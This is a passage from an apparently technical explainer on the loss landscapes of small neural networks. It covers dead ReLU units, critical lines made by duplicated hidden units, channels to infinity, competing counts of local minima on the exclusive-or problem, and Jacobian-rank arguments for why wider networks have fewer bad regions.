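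|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | −0.26 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −0.18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output unit is off for the last three samples, so they contribute nothing to the gradient, even though two of them have the largest errors in the table. Only the sample (0, 0) contributes, and its output is too high. The slope is 0.4 for the output bias, 0.08 and 0.04 for the two outgoing weights, and −0.16 and −0.08 for the two hidden biases. The slope is zero for the four input weights, because both inputs of this sample are zero.

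Gradient descent therefore lowers the output bias, makes both outgoing weights more negative and raises both hidden biases. With a step size of 0.1, the output for (0, 0) falls from 0.20 to 0.15 in one step, and by about a quarter at each step after that. After ten steps the error is within 0.001 of 2. The same changes move the output unit further from switching on for the other three samples. For (0, 1), its weighted sum falls from −0.26 to about −0.50.

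In the limit, the network outputs 0 for every input and all nine slopes are zero. Its error is 2, twice that of the constant answer 0.5, which even the linear model can reach. This is a bad local minimum, because small changes to the weights leave the output unit off for those three samples and so can't reduce the error. It also borders a region where the output unit is off for all four samples and any small change to the weights leaves the error at exactly 2.

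Freedman reports something similar from the training runs, but concludes only that a search from an unlucky starting point will get stuck on a plateau. The calculation shows one way this can happen. The output layer has only one ReLU unit, so if that unit is dead, it blocks all learning. Removing the ReLU from the output fixes this. The outputs at $a = b = 1$ would then be 0.20, −0.26, −0.18 and −0.62, and all four samples would contribute to the gradient.

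### Copied units and lines of critical points

Duplicated units can cause a plateau even if no unit is dead or saturated. If two hidden units have the same incoming weights, they produce the same output $f(z)$ and together contribute $(v_1 + v_2)f(z)$, so only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the error. The point halfway between two exclusive-or solutions has such a pair, each with an outgoing weight of −0.5. Changing these weights to 0.5 and −1.5 leaves the error at 6.75. The point lies on a level line that runs to infinity both ways, but it isn't on a plateau because the surface slopes in other directions.

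Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, prove that some of these level lines consist entirely of critical points. Such a line arises when we take a smaller network at a critical point and replace a hidden unit that has outgoing weight $v$ with two copies that have outgoing weights $\lambda v$ and $(1-\lambda)v$. The larger network computes the same function, and its gradient is zero for every value of $\lambda$.

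To see why, let $e_i$ be the output minus the target on sample $i$, and $\tilde x_i$ that sample's inputs with a 1 added for the bias. The gradient for the original unit's outgoing weight is $2\sum_i e_i f(z_i)$, and for its incoming weights it is $2v\sum_i e_i f'(z_i)\,\tilde x_i$. Both gradients are zero at a critical point, so both sums are zero as long as $v$ isn't. The gradients for the copies contain the same two sums, multiplied by different constants, so they are zero too.

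Whether such a line traps training depends on what happens when the copies separate. Move the incoming weights of one copy by $(1-\lambda)\delta$ and those of the other by $-\lambda\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and to second order the error changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\delta^{\top} A\,\delta, \qquad A = 2v\sum_i e_i f''(z_i)\,\tilde x_i\tilde x_i^{\top}$$

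The factor $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is positive when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. The rest depends on the eigenvalues of $A$. Fukumizu and Amari prove the following for a network with one output, assuming the smaller network is at a local minimum with positive curvature in every direction.

| Eigenvalues of $A$ | Points with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 | Points with $\lambda$ below 0 or above 1 |
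|---|---|---|
| All positive | Local minima | Saddles |
| All negative | Saddles | Local minima |
| Some positive, some negative | Saddles | Saddles |

The points at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ are saddles in all three cases. If $A$ has eigenvalues of both signs, some way of separating the copies always lowers the error. With ReLU, $f''$ is zero except on the folds, so this test is inconclusive.

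A network with one input and no biases has only one incoming weight per hidden unit, so $A$ is a single number. Unless $A$ is zero, part of the line must consist of local minima. Fukumizu and Amari tested this case with 100 samples. The best network with one hidden unit had an outgoing weight of 0.984, and $A$ was 1.910. They copied the unit, split the outgoing weight equally, and computed the error at a million random nearby points. The error was higher at all of them than at the split network, although a network with two hidden units could fit the data much better.

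In another experiment, they started a network with three hidden units close to a segment of local minima and trained it on one sample at a time. The error barely moved for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped sharply. In their explanation, the segment attracts the weights from all sides, but single-sample updates are noisy and make the weights drift along it at random. The weights eventually pass the end of the segment and reach a part of the line made up of saddles, where the error can fall. Because the network computes the same function all along the segment, you can't tell from a long plateau on a training curve how close the weights are to the end. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) survey points of this kind, which they call singularities, and also connect them with plateaus and slow learning.

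### How often training stops at copied units

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often this happens from ordinary random starts. They trained networks with two inputs, one output and one to five hidden units, running each size 100 to 1,600 times and using numerical equation solvers to follow the gradient very precisely. Without biases, 10% to 30% of the runs ended on a segment of local minima. Networks of different sizes finished with exactly the same error, and the larger ones contained hidden units with identical incoming weights, so training had in effect stopped at a smaller network's solution.

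When Martinelli and colleagues added biases, almost all of these plateaus disappeared. A bias adds a row and a column to $A$, so one more eigenvalue must have the same sign as the others. That doesn't explain why the drop is so large, and they note that the eigenvalues' signs are generally hard to predict. Nearly all practical networks have biases, so the high rates found without them are probably a poor guide to ordinary training.

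More outputs make the trap even rarer. If a hidden unit feeds $n$ units in the next layer, each copy has $n$ outgoing weights. We can increase any one of them and decrease the other copy's matching weight by the same amount without changing what the network computes. The set of equivalent networks is then $n$-dimensional instead of a line. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) describes this whole set as a plateau of critical points, but Fukumizu and Amari say that the error is the same throughout the set while the gradient is generally zero only along a line within it.

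The gradient formula supports Fukumizu and Amari. With several outputs, the gradient for a copy's incoming weights combines the errors at all of them, weighted by that copy's outgoing weights. This combination is guaranteed to be zero, as it was in the smaller network, only if the copy's outgoing weights are in the same proportions as the original unit's. Shifting outgoing weight between the copies in other proportions leaves the error unchanged but generally creates a slope. Every point on the critical line then has neighbours with the same error from which the error can decrease, so the whole line consists of saddles. The number of such lines grows factorially with width, but most of them probably can't trap training permanently.

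Two hidden units that start training as exact copies, with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weight, receive the same gradient, so they stay identical at every step. A 2-2-1 network that starts this way behaves like a network with one hidden unit, and its error on exclusive-or can't fall below 2/3. This is why training starts from random weights rather than equal ones.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove a more general version that covers groups of cloned units and holds for any training data. They also trained small networks, widened them with cloned units and continued training. Neither plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of samples at each step, nor Adam separated the clones, because random batches give both clones the same noise.

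A disturbance that affects the clones differently separates them. In fully connected networks, a single step with added noise of 1% of the gradient's length was enough to start an escape from the cloned state. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also worked. Vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, escaped too but didn't move far from the cloned state. Batch normalisation and layer normalisation helped to prevent dead and duplicated units but couldn't separate perfect clones.

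Perfect clones are artificial, but Joudaki and colleagues also saw near-duplicates and dead units accumulate by themselves. When they trained several types of network on a sequence of 40 image-classification tasks, training accuracy on new tasks fell as the share of dead or duplicated units rose. This correlation fits the idea that these units trap learning, but doesn't prove that they caused the decline.

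### Channels to infinity

Martinelli and colleagues found that their networks often ended up in another kind of flat region, which they call a channel to infinity. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two hidden units become more and more alike, while their outgoing weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative. The error keeps falling, but so slowly that the point where training stops looks like an ordinary flat minimum.

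The two large outgoing weights nearly cancel, and the small difference between the units is what the network uses. Let the incoming weights be $w + \epsilon\Delta$ and $w - \epsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1 and $\epsilon$ is half the distance between them. Give the units the outgoing weights $\frac{c}{2} + \frac{a}{2\epsilon}$ and $\frac{c}{2} - \frac{a}{2\epsilon}$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, their joint contribution approaches

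$$c\,f(w\cdot x) + a\,(\Delta\cdot x)\,f'(w\cdot x)$$

because the difference between two nearby values of $f$, divided by the distance, approaches a derivative. The second term is a gated linear unit: a linear function of the input, $a(\Delta\cdot x)$, multiplied by a gate, $f'(w\cdot x)$, that lets more or less of it through. If $f$ is softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU, the gate is the logistic function.

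An example using tanh units with one input, $w = \Delta = a = 1$ and $c = 0$, shows why the slope is so low. At $x = 1$ the limit is 0.4200. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the outgoing weights are 5 and −5 and the pair gives 0.4210. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, they are 50 and −50 and the output is within about 0.00001 of the limit. Making the weights ten times larger therefore brings the output only about 0.001 closer to the limit. In general, each doubling of the outgoing weights makes the slope along the channel about eight times gentler.

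To count channels, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from random starts, this time with biases. They varied the number of inputs, the number of hidden units and the roughness of the target function. A network counted as being in a channel if it met three conditions:

- The length of its weight vector was more than 1,000.
- The cosine distance between the incoming weights of two hidden units was below 0.001, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 2.6 degrees.
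- More than 90% of the weight updates, measured by length, lay within the directions that belong to the channel.

The group found that channels appeared with substantial probability on every dataset, and more often when the target function was rougher. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer, sometimes in several layers at once. Biases removed almost all the plateaus made by copied units but did not remove the channels.

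In the channels, the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue was close to zero, as we would expect for a nearly flat floor, but its largest eigenvalue was higher than at ordinary minima and kept rising during training. A channel therefore becomes flatter along its length and steeper across it. Each doubling of the outgoing weights roughly quadruples the largest eigenvalue, and gradient descent with a fixed step size can't follow the channel further once this eigenvalue reaches 2 divided by the step size. In a test with only four weights, stochastic gradient descent and Adam both found the entrance easily but got stuck not far inside.

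Getting stuck in a channel may do little harm. The errors in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima, and the pair of units already approximates a gated linear unit near the entrance. In the four-weight test, the lowest error was at the infinite end of a channel. Martinelli and colleagues couldn't prove that the error keeps falling all the way to infinity in general, but their solvers never came to rest in a channel. The error also kept falling when the researchers repeatedly halved $\epsilon$ to move along a channel faster.

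ReLU networks can have channels too. The 2-2-1 network can compute $[f(x_1 + \epsilon x_2) - f(x_1)]/\epsilon$, which for small $\epsilon$ is close to $x_2$ where $x_1$ is positive and to 0 where it is negative. But with a finite number of samples, the folds can stop training before it gets far along such a channel. Martinelli and colleagues expect large models to have channels, but they have only measured how often channels occur in networks with at most 16 units per hidden layer.

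## Whether extra weights add local minima: the evidence from exclusive-or

Researchers have looked for bad local minima on the exclusive-or surface since the 1980s, and their results seem to conflict. Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, proves that there are none. Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, count 136 minima, most of them bad. Two later groups varied the number of hidden units and disagree about whether wider networks have more minima or fewer. Much of the conflict arises because the groups used different networks and error measures and counted different things.

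### One hidden unit with direct links

A network with a single hidden unit can compute exclusive-or if the inputs also connect directly to the output. With logistic units, its output is

$$y = f\big(u_0 + u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 + v f(w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)\big)$$

which contains seven weights. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1996), in *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima*, proved that every critical point on this surface is either a global minimum with zero error or a saddle. An earlier report of theirs, *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, sketches the proof for squared error and targets of 0.1 and 0.9, which a logistic output can reach with finite weights.

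We can work out where the error is zero. Since $f(2.197) = 0.9$, the weighted sum at the output must be −2.197 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 2.197 for the other two samples. Adding the conditions for the first pair and subtracting those for the second removes $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$:

$$v\,[f(w_0) - f(w_0+w_1) - f(w_0+w_2) + f(w_0+w_1+w_2)] = -8.79$$

The bracket is zero only if $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 + w_2 + 2w_0 = 0$. For any other values of the three hidden weights, this equation gives $v$, and the original conditions then give the remaining weights. The solutions therefore form a three-dimensional valley floor.

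The saddles can be extremely flat. At one of them, $u_0 = -0.5$, $v = 1$ and the other weights are zero, so the output is 0.5 for every sample and the error (half the sum of squares, in this work) is 0.32. Changing a single weight never lowers the error, so the point looks like a minimum if we plot the error against one weight at a time. But if we raise $w_1$ and $w_2$ to 0.1 and lower $u_1$ and $u_2$ to −0.025, the error falls to about 0.31999. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, recounts that two earlier papers had claimed bad local minima for exclusive-or, and that Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers showed that points from both are saddles.

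Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers also started training at the saddle where all seven weights are zero. Gradient descent on all four samples at once made no progress. When they updated the weights after each sample, training escaped the saddle and reached almost zero error. The gradient at the saddle is zero only because the gradients of the four samples cancel. For a single sample, the slope along the output bias is the sample's error multiplied by the slope of the output unit. This product is non-zero unless the network fits that sample or the output unit is saturated.

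They conclude that training finds a solution with probability one, because the saddles have zero volume in weight space. Zero volume alone doesn't establish this, since a single minimum also has zero volume, yet gradient descent converges to it from a whole region around it.

### Two and three hidden units

The 2-2-1 network has no direct links, and some of its minima are bad. In *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers find that all the bad minima lie in regions where one or both hidden units are saturated for at least two samples. But they also prove that from any finite weights, there is a path to zero error along which the error always decreases. The bad minima therefore exist only at infinite weights, which agrees with Hamey's result.

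Suppose, for example, that both hidden units are so saturated that each gives the same output for (1, 0) as for (1, 1). The network then gives the same output for both samples. Their targets are 1 and 0, so the best output for both is 0.5, and the summed squared error is at least 0.5. With finite weights, the hidden outputs still differ slightly, and the network can in principle magnify the difference, but rounding on a computer may remove it altogether. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers use this to explain why experiments with higher numerical precision find fewer "local minima".

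Gradient descent may not follow a downhill path even when one exists. The steepest way down may lead towards ever larger weights, with the error levelling off above zero. Bland reproduces results from Hirose and colleagues (1991), who varied the range of the starting weights. Every run failed when the weights started between −0.05 and 0.05. None failed with limits of ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed with ±5. The failures at small weights probably come from the flat saddle around zero, and those at large weights from saturation. Neither explanation requires a bad minimum at finite weights. Bland also complains that some authors call a point a local minimum whenever training fails to leave it within a set number of steps, a test that depends on the training settings as well as on the surface.

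Bland's own search covered many millions of weight settings of the 2-2-1 network with logistic units and squared error. The solutions fell into 16 separate clusters, each with a nearly flat floor. Swapping the hidden units or reversing their signs produces eight copies of any solution, so the 16 clusters represent two kinds of solution. The two lines defined by the hidden units cut off the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of the input square in one kind, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other. Bland concludes that the surface has exactly 16 minima and that all of them are solutions. The search is good evidence for the 16 clusters, but weaker evidence that there are no other minima, because Bland searched specifically for solutions. Bland acknowledges that the arguments against other claimed minima are informal.

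Adding a third hidden unit doesn't guarantee a better error surface. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, found a whole region of local minima with non-zero error for this network. Their result is a counterexample to an earlier theorem that seemed to rule out bad local minima for any network with one hidden layer and exactly one fewer hidden unit than training samples (three units for exclusive-or). The theorem's proof holds only under an unusual definition of a local minimum, whereas the usual definition can include every point on a flat floor.

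### How a penalty on the weights creates minima

Coetzee and Stonick also study a 2-2-1 network, but they add a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error. The hidden and output units are tanh units, the inputs are −1 and 1, and the targets are −0.8 and 0.8. To find saddles as well as minima, they start from a simple system of equations with a known solution and gradually deform it into the equations for a zero gradient, tracking the solution as it moves.

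A search from 250 starting points found 61 kinds of critical point, of which 17 are minima and 44 are saddles. A standard descent method, which can find only minima, also found 17. Swapping the hidden units and reversing their signs gives up to eight copies of each kind. Counting eight copies of each gives the 488 solutions in the paper's title, including 136 minima. These totals are slightly too high because some points have fewer copies, such as the point with all weights at zero, which has only one.

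The network classifies all four samples correctly at only four of the 17 kinds of minimum, and gets two right at the other 13. The word "solutions" in the title therefore means weights at which the gradient is zero, and most of these don't solve exclusive-or.

The penalty helps explain why this surface has bad minima at finite weights. The function $e^{-w}$ keeps falling as $w$ grows, but $e^{-w} + 0.05w^2$ has a minimum near $w = 1.75$. In the same way, a penalty can move a minimum from infinity to finite weights. It can also turn the saddle at zero weights into a minimum. The errors of the four samples cancel there, so without the penalty the surface is flat to second order along the hidden units' weights, and any penalty makes it curve upward.

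Coetzee and Stonick also studied a harder task with 45 samples and five hidden units. They found 28 kinds of minimum and at least 1,694 kinds of saddle, so the ratio of saddles to minima rose from about 2.6 to 60. Counting all the copies of each kind, there are more than 6.6 million critical points, including over 107,000 minima. Only two of the 28 kinds of minimum classify every sample correctly. Because the task changed along with the width, these numbers don't isolate the effect of adding hidden units.

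### One to six hidden units: more minima, but good ones

Mehta, Zhao, Bernal and Wales isolate the effect of extra weights in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* by keeping the task fixed and varying the hidden layer from one to six tanh units. Their network has two outputs, which it converts into probabilities for the answers 0 and 1. With $N$ hidden units it has $5N + 2$ weights, so the largest network has 32. The error is the average cross-entropy plus $\mu$ times the sum of the squared weights, biases included, with $\mu$ ranging from 0.1 down to 0.000001. The penalty removes the perfectly flat valleys that would make separate minima hard to count.

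Mehta and colleagues aimed for a nearly exhaustive search. One program jumped at random from one minimum to another, running downhill after each jump. Other programs then looked for the lowest passes between pairs of minima. These passes are saddles of index one, where the index is the number of directions in which the surface curves downward. The team treated minima with identical errors as copies and counted them once.

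The numbers of minima and index-one saddles grew rapidly with width, and so did the ratio of saddles to minima. The results appear as tree diagrams of the minima and the passes between them, without a table of counts. The only count in the text is for six hidden units and $\mu = 0.01$, where there are two minima besides the one at zero weights.

| Hidden units, at $\mu = 0.000001$ | Weights | How well the minima fit the data (all-zero point excluded) |
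|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Some fit badly |
| 2 | 12 | Some fit well, some badly |
| 3 to 6 | 17 to 32 | All fit well |

Mehta and colleagues measured fit as the chance that a network gives a higher probability of 1 to a sample with target 1 than to a sample with target 0. Exclusive-or has only four such pairs of samples. The bad minima scored 0.75 or, in one case with a single hidden unit, 0.5, while the good ones scored almost exactly 1. The vertical scale of the diagrams shrinks by a factor of 5,000 from two to three hidden units. From three units up, the surface has more and more minima, but their errors are almost the same.

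A stronger penalty reduces the number of minima, because minima and saddles merge in the fold catastrophes described earlier. It also makes the fit less exact. With six hidden units, the probability of the correct answer is between 0.85 and 0.91 at the two minima for $\mu = 0.01$, and at least 0.99 for $\mu = 0.001$ or less. One of the two minima at $\mu = 0.01$ uses all six hidden units. The other uses three, and every weight of the remaining three is zero. At the weakest penalty, every minimum uses all six.

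The point with all weights at zero is a bad minimum for every width and every penalty. But in the network with one hidden unit, the lowest pass out of it is only about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ higher than the minimum. A barrier this low would hardly affect ordinary training, although the almost flat surface nearby could still slow it down.

### Why the two-unit solution becomes a saddle

Any critical point of a small network is also a critical point of a larger one if the added hidden units have only zero weights. An added unit then outputs $\tanh(0) = 0$, so changing its outgoing weights has no effect, and because those weights are zero, changing its incoming weights has no effect either. The solution with two hidden units therefore exists in every wider network. Mehta and colleagues found that in a network with $N$ hidden units it is always a saddle of index $N - 2$ rather than a minimum,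 with one downhill direction for each added unit.

We can see why from the curvatures. Let $e_i$ be the predicted probability of 1 minus the target for sample $i$, and let $\tilde x_i$ be the sample's inputs with a 1 added for the bias. Define

$$g = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_i e_i\,\tilde x_i$$

which measures how far the remaining errors still vary with the inputs or fail to average zero. An added unit has five weights: two from the inputs, a bias and two to the outputs. At zero, the curvatures in their five directions are

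$$2\mu - \sqrt{2}\,|g|, \quad 2\mu, \quad 2\mu, \quad 2\mu, \quad 2\mu + \sqrt{2}\,|g|$$

where $|g|$ is the length of $g$. Only the first can be negative, so each added unit contributes at most one downhill direction. It does so if the remaining errors are large enough compared with the penalty. At the all-zero point, $g$ is zero and all five curvatures are positive, which is why that point remains a minimum.

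The new downhill direction can lower the penalty without improving the fit. At a critical point, the slope along each output bias $c$ must be zero, so the average error has magnitude $2\mu|c|$. That makes the first curvature negative whenever $|c|$ is above about 0.71. A two-unit solution with nearly saturated tanh units needs an output bias about as large as the output itself, so when the penalty is weak, the bias easily exceeds 0.71. A third unit can replace part of that bias and lower the total penalty. This probably explains why the smallest useful solution that remains a minimum in the wider network has three hidden units, although two are enough to compute exclusive-or.

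Extra units can also remove minima that prevent a good fit. In *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, Gamst and Walker (2017) built a ReLU network with five layers of five units and recorded its output, a fast zigzag added to a slow curve. They trained networks of the same size to reproduce it. All 320,000 runs failed, even though an exact solution existed, and most networks learned only the slow curve. They report that such minima tend to become saddles in larger networks, and show a network with ten layers of ten units that learned a more complex function. That network is wider and deeper, and they show only one run, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence about width.

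### Two to twenty hidden units: fewer error levels

Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that wider networks have fewer local minima. They trained networks with one, two or three hidden layers on exclusive-or, with 2, 4 or 20 units in each layer. The hidden units were exponential linear units (ELUs), which output $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z - 1$ for negative $z$. Each network had one logistic output, and the error was cross-entropy without a penalty.

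Bosman and colleagues explored the surface with gradient walks. At each step, the gradient determines whether each weight moves up or down, but the size of the move is random. The walks started with weights between −1 and 1 or between −10 and 10. There were twice as many walks as weights, so a network with one hidden layer got 18 walks at width 2 and 162 at width 20. Small-step walks had 1,000 steps and large-step walks had 100.

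The researchers then plotted each visited point's error against the length of its gradient. Where the cloud of points comes down to zero gradient, there is what they call an attractor. They used the Hessian to check whether the surface curves upward in every direction there. For small steps and starting weights between −1 and 1, one hidden layer gave the following counts:

| Hidden units | Weights | Attractors with different errors | Bad local minima among them |
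|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 81 | 2 | 0 |

The number of attractors also fell with width in networks with two hidden layers, but adding layers did not reduce it. With large steps, Bosman and colleagues found four attractors at width 2 whether the network had one, two or three hidden layers, and two attractors at width 4. Extra layers did make the surface flatter around the attractors, and each one increased the largest gradients about tenfold.

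These counts depend on the sampling. With four hidden units, the network has three attractors with small steps but only two with large ones. The zero at width 20 is also less certain than it looks, because both attractors there failed the test for upward curvature, including the one at the lowest error. A wide network has many weights that it doesn't need, and changing them hardly affects the error, so some curvatures are zero and the test is inconclusive. A flat bad minimum would also fail it.

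The test can also indicate minima where there are none. In a companion paper, *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019), Bosman and colleagues applied it to a logistic 2-2-1 network. They found four attractors with upward curvature for both error measures and concluded that exclusive-or definitely has local minima. This seems to contradict the proof that such a network has no bad minima at finite weights. The walks may have entered valleys that descend very slowly towards infinite weights. The function $e^{-w}$, for example, has a tiny slope and upward curvature when $w$ is large, but no minimum.

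Bosman and colleagues also sampled the surface for handwritten digits. For large-step walks from the wider starting range, increasing the width from 10 to 100 units raised training accuracy from 61% to 87% with one hidden layer and from 15% to 91% with three. Adding layers without adding width generally lowered accuracy. This supports the view that width makes low points easier to find, although the walks sample the surface and are not a normal training method.

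### Counting minima and counting error levels

The two sets of results are compatible because the groups counted different things. Suppose a narrow network has three minima with errors of 0.001, 0.35 and 0.48, and a wide network has 50 minima with errors between 0.0010 and 0.0011. These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern that Mehta and colleagues describe. The number of distinct minima would rise from 3 to 50, but a chart of error against gradient would show three attractors for the narrow network and one for the wide network. The companion paper warns that such charts can't be used to count distinct minima, because they don't show how far apart the points are in weight space.

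Mehta and colleagues also use the error to recognise copies, but they compare errors so precisely that a tiny difference counts as a separate minimum. Their studies differ in other ways too:

| | Mehta and colleagues | Bosman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 1 to 6, tanh | 2, 4 or 20 per layer, ELU |
| Outputs | Two | One |
| Error | Cross-entropy plus a penalty on all weights | Cross-entropy |
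| Search | Nearly exhaustive | A limited number of walks |
| Effect of width | More minima | Fewer error levels |

Walks can miss attractors that draw in descents from only a small part of the space. This makes the count of minima less reliable, but it matters less for predicting training, which is also unlikely to find those attractors. On this evidence, extra hidden units add local minima to the penalised exclusive-or surface. But when the network has at least three units and the penalty is weak, almost all the added minima are good enough that it doesn't matter which one training reaches.

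None of these exclusive-or studies tests the effect of folds, because tanh, logistic and ELU units don't create any; the ELU's slope is 1 on both sides of zero. A ReLU network can also have a bad minimum at finite weights without any penalty, as the dead end on Freedman's surface shows.

A decisive comparison would use the same network, error measure and starting weights at every width from two to at least 20, once with tanh and once with ReLU. It would gradually reduce the penalty towards zero, to separate the minima that the penalty creates from those that the task itself creates. At each width, it would report the number of distinct minima, the number of error levels at a stated precision and the share of minima that fit the data badly. It would also need to measure how often ordinary training ends at a bad minimum, because the harm depends more on how often training reaches bad minima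 than on how many exist.

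## Why bad regions become a smaller share of the surface as networks widen

The finding that extra hidden units mostly add good minima comes from exclusive-or, a single small task, and may not hold for others. Two counting arguments apply to a much wider range of networks. One is based on the number of activation regions that can't contain a smooth bad minimum, and the other on the number of solutions relative to the number of critical points inherited from narrower networks. Both counts become more favourable to training as networks widen. However, bad minima exist at every width, and the counts don't measure how hard training is.

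### When a zero gradient means zero error

Karhadkar and colleagues start from the Jacobian, a matrix $J$ with one row for each of the $n$ samples and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the output for that sample changes with that weight. If $e$ is the list of errors, output minus target, the gradient of the summed squared error is

$$\nabla E = 2J^{\top}e$$

The Jacobian has rank $n$ when its rows are linearly independent. Some small change to the weights can then move any one output while the others stay still. In that case, every smooth critical point is a global minimum, and the proof takes two lines:

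1. At a smooth critical point $J^{\top}e = 0$, so the rows of $J$ cancel when we multiply each by its sample's error and add them up.
2. Linearly independent rows can cancel only if every multiplier is zero, so every error is zero.

Without full rank, the gradient can be zero while errors remain, as in the linear model for exclusive-or. Its Jacobian has four rows, one $(x_1, x_2, 1)$ for each sample, but only three columns, so its rank is at most 3. At the lowest point of the error surface, the errors are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The rows multiplied by these errors sum to zero, so the gradient is zero although the model is wrong on every sample.

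A network therefore needs at least as many weights as samples, but that alone isn't enough. The 2-2-1 network has nine weights for four samples, but if both of its ReLU units are dead, only the output bias affects the outputs. Changing it shifts all four outputs by the same amount, so the rank is 1.

### How many regions pass the test

Within an activation region of a network with one hidden layer, the rank depends only on which units are on for which samples, as long as no outgoing weight is zero. For exclusive-or, a unit that is on for one, two or three samples can change the outputs for those samples independently, because no three corners of the square lie on a line. The output bias adds one more direction, so the rank is 4 if such units together cover at least three samples. The rank is also 4 if at least one such unit exists and another unit is on for all four samples.

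| Hidden units | Activation regions | Share of regions with rank 4 | Share of volume with rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 196 | 71% | 47% |
| 4 | 38,416 | 97.2% | 85% |
| 9 | about 20.7 billion | 99.995% | 99.4% |

The last column is the chance that random incoming weights, drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero, land in a region with rank 4. This chance is lower than the share of regions with rank 4 because each unit's two largest regions, where the unit is on for all four samples or for none, help least in reaching that rank. Each takes up about 28% of the unit's weight space. Still, both percentages approach 100% as the network widens.

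A region can fail the test without having a bad minimum. It can also pass without containing a solution, as four regions do when the network has a single hidden unit, since no network of that size can compute exclusive-or. Those four regions have no smooth critical points with a non-zero outgoing weight.

Karhadkar and colleagues prove a general version. With $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden ReLU units, all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the regions pass for almost every dataset if

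$$k \ge \max\left(\frac{n}{d},\; C\log\frac{n}{\epsilon d}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant that they don't specify. The first term means that the hidden layer must have at least as many incoming weights as there are samples. For 10,000 samples with 100 inputs each, that is 100 units. The second term comes from a theorem about random matrices of zeros and ones. A large square matrix of this kind rarely has linearly dependent rows, and the chance falls by a factor of roughly 0.71 for each unit of size. The on-off patterns of the hidden units form such a matrix.

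One limit of this result is that $\epsilon$ is a fraction of all $2^{nk}$ conceivable on-off patterns, including those of empty regions, which no setting of the weights can produce. With two inputs, a bias and 100 samples, each unit can produce only 9,902 of about $10^{30}$ patterns. The exceptional fraction could therefore, in principle, include every region that exists. This can't happen when there are at least as many inputs as samples, because then no region is empty.

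The result also doesn't cover minima on folds, where the gradient doesn't exist, or points where an outgoing weight is zero. Those points have zero volume, but a penalty on the weights can create minima there, as it does on the penalised exclusive-or surface.

For data with a single input, Karhadkar and colleagues remove all three limits. A unit with one input and a bias is on for the samples to one side of a threshold, so it has only $2n$ possible patterns. With at least $2n\ln(n/\epsilon)$ hidden units, all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the non-empty regions are free of bad minima, even on folds. The proof uses the fact that enough randomly drawn units almost certainly include every pattern that the rank needs. For 100 samples and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this takes about 1,840 units. If slightly more than that number of outgoing weights are positive and as many are negative, most regions also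 contain solutions.

Similar results hold for volume, provided that the samples are far enough apart. Two nearly identical samples activate almost all the same units, so the network needs many more units to change their outputs separately. In experiments with random data and random starting weights, the width needed for full rank grew in proportion to the number of samples, and more slowly when there were more inputs. In deep networks, the last hidden layer only has to be slightly wider than the number of samples, and the earlier layers can be much narrower, although the theorem for this case again counts activation patterns that cannot occur.

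### Weight decay raises the required width

Adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights changes the condition for a critical point to $J^{\top}e = -\lambda w$, so a full-rank Jacobian no longer forces the errors to zero. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) proves that most regions contain a global minimum and no bad local minimum once the width is around the smaller of $n^d$ and $2^n$, up to a logarithmic factor. For 100 samples and two inputs, this is on the order of 10,000 units, compared with 50 for the first term of the condition without a penalty. An example with orthogonal inputs shows that the large width isn't just an artefact of the proof.

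A penalty on large weights rules out most solutions, although it seems as if it should make the surface more like a bowl. Many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, but very few do so with the smallest possible weights. Boursier and colleagues therefore count a minimum as bad if it uses larger weights than necessary, even if it fits every sample. Such a minimum is acceptable if the only aim is a low training error. They also show that training from small starting weights can end at one of these minima even when nearly all regions are good.

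### Solutions and inherited critical points

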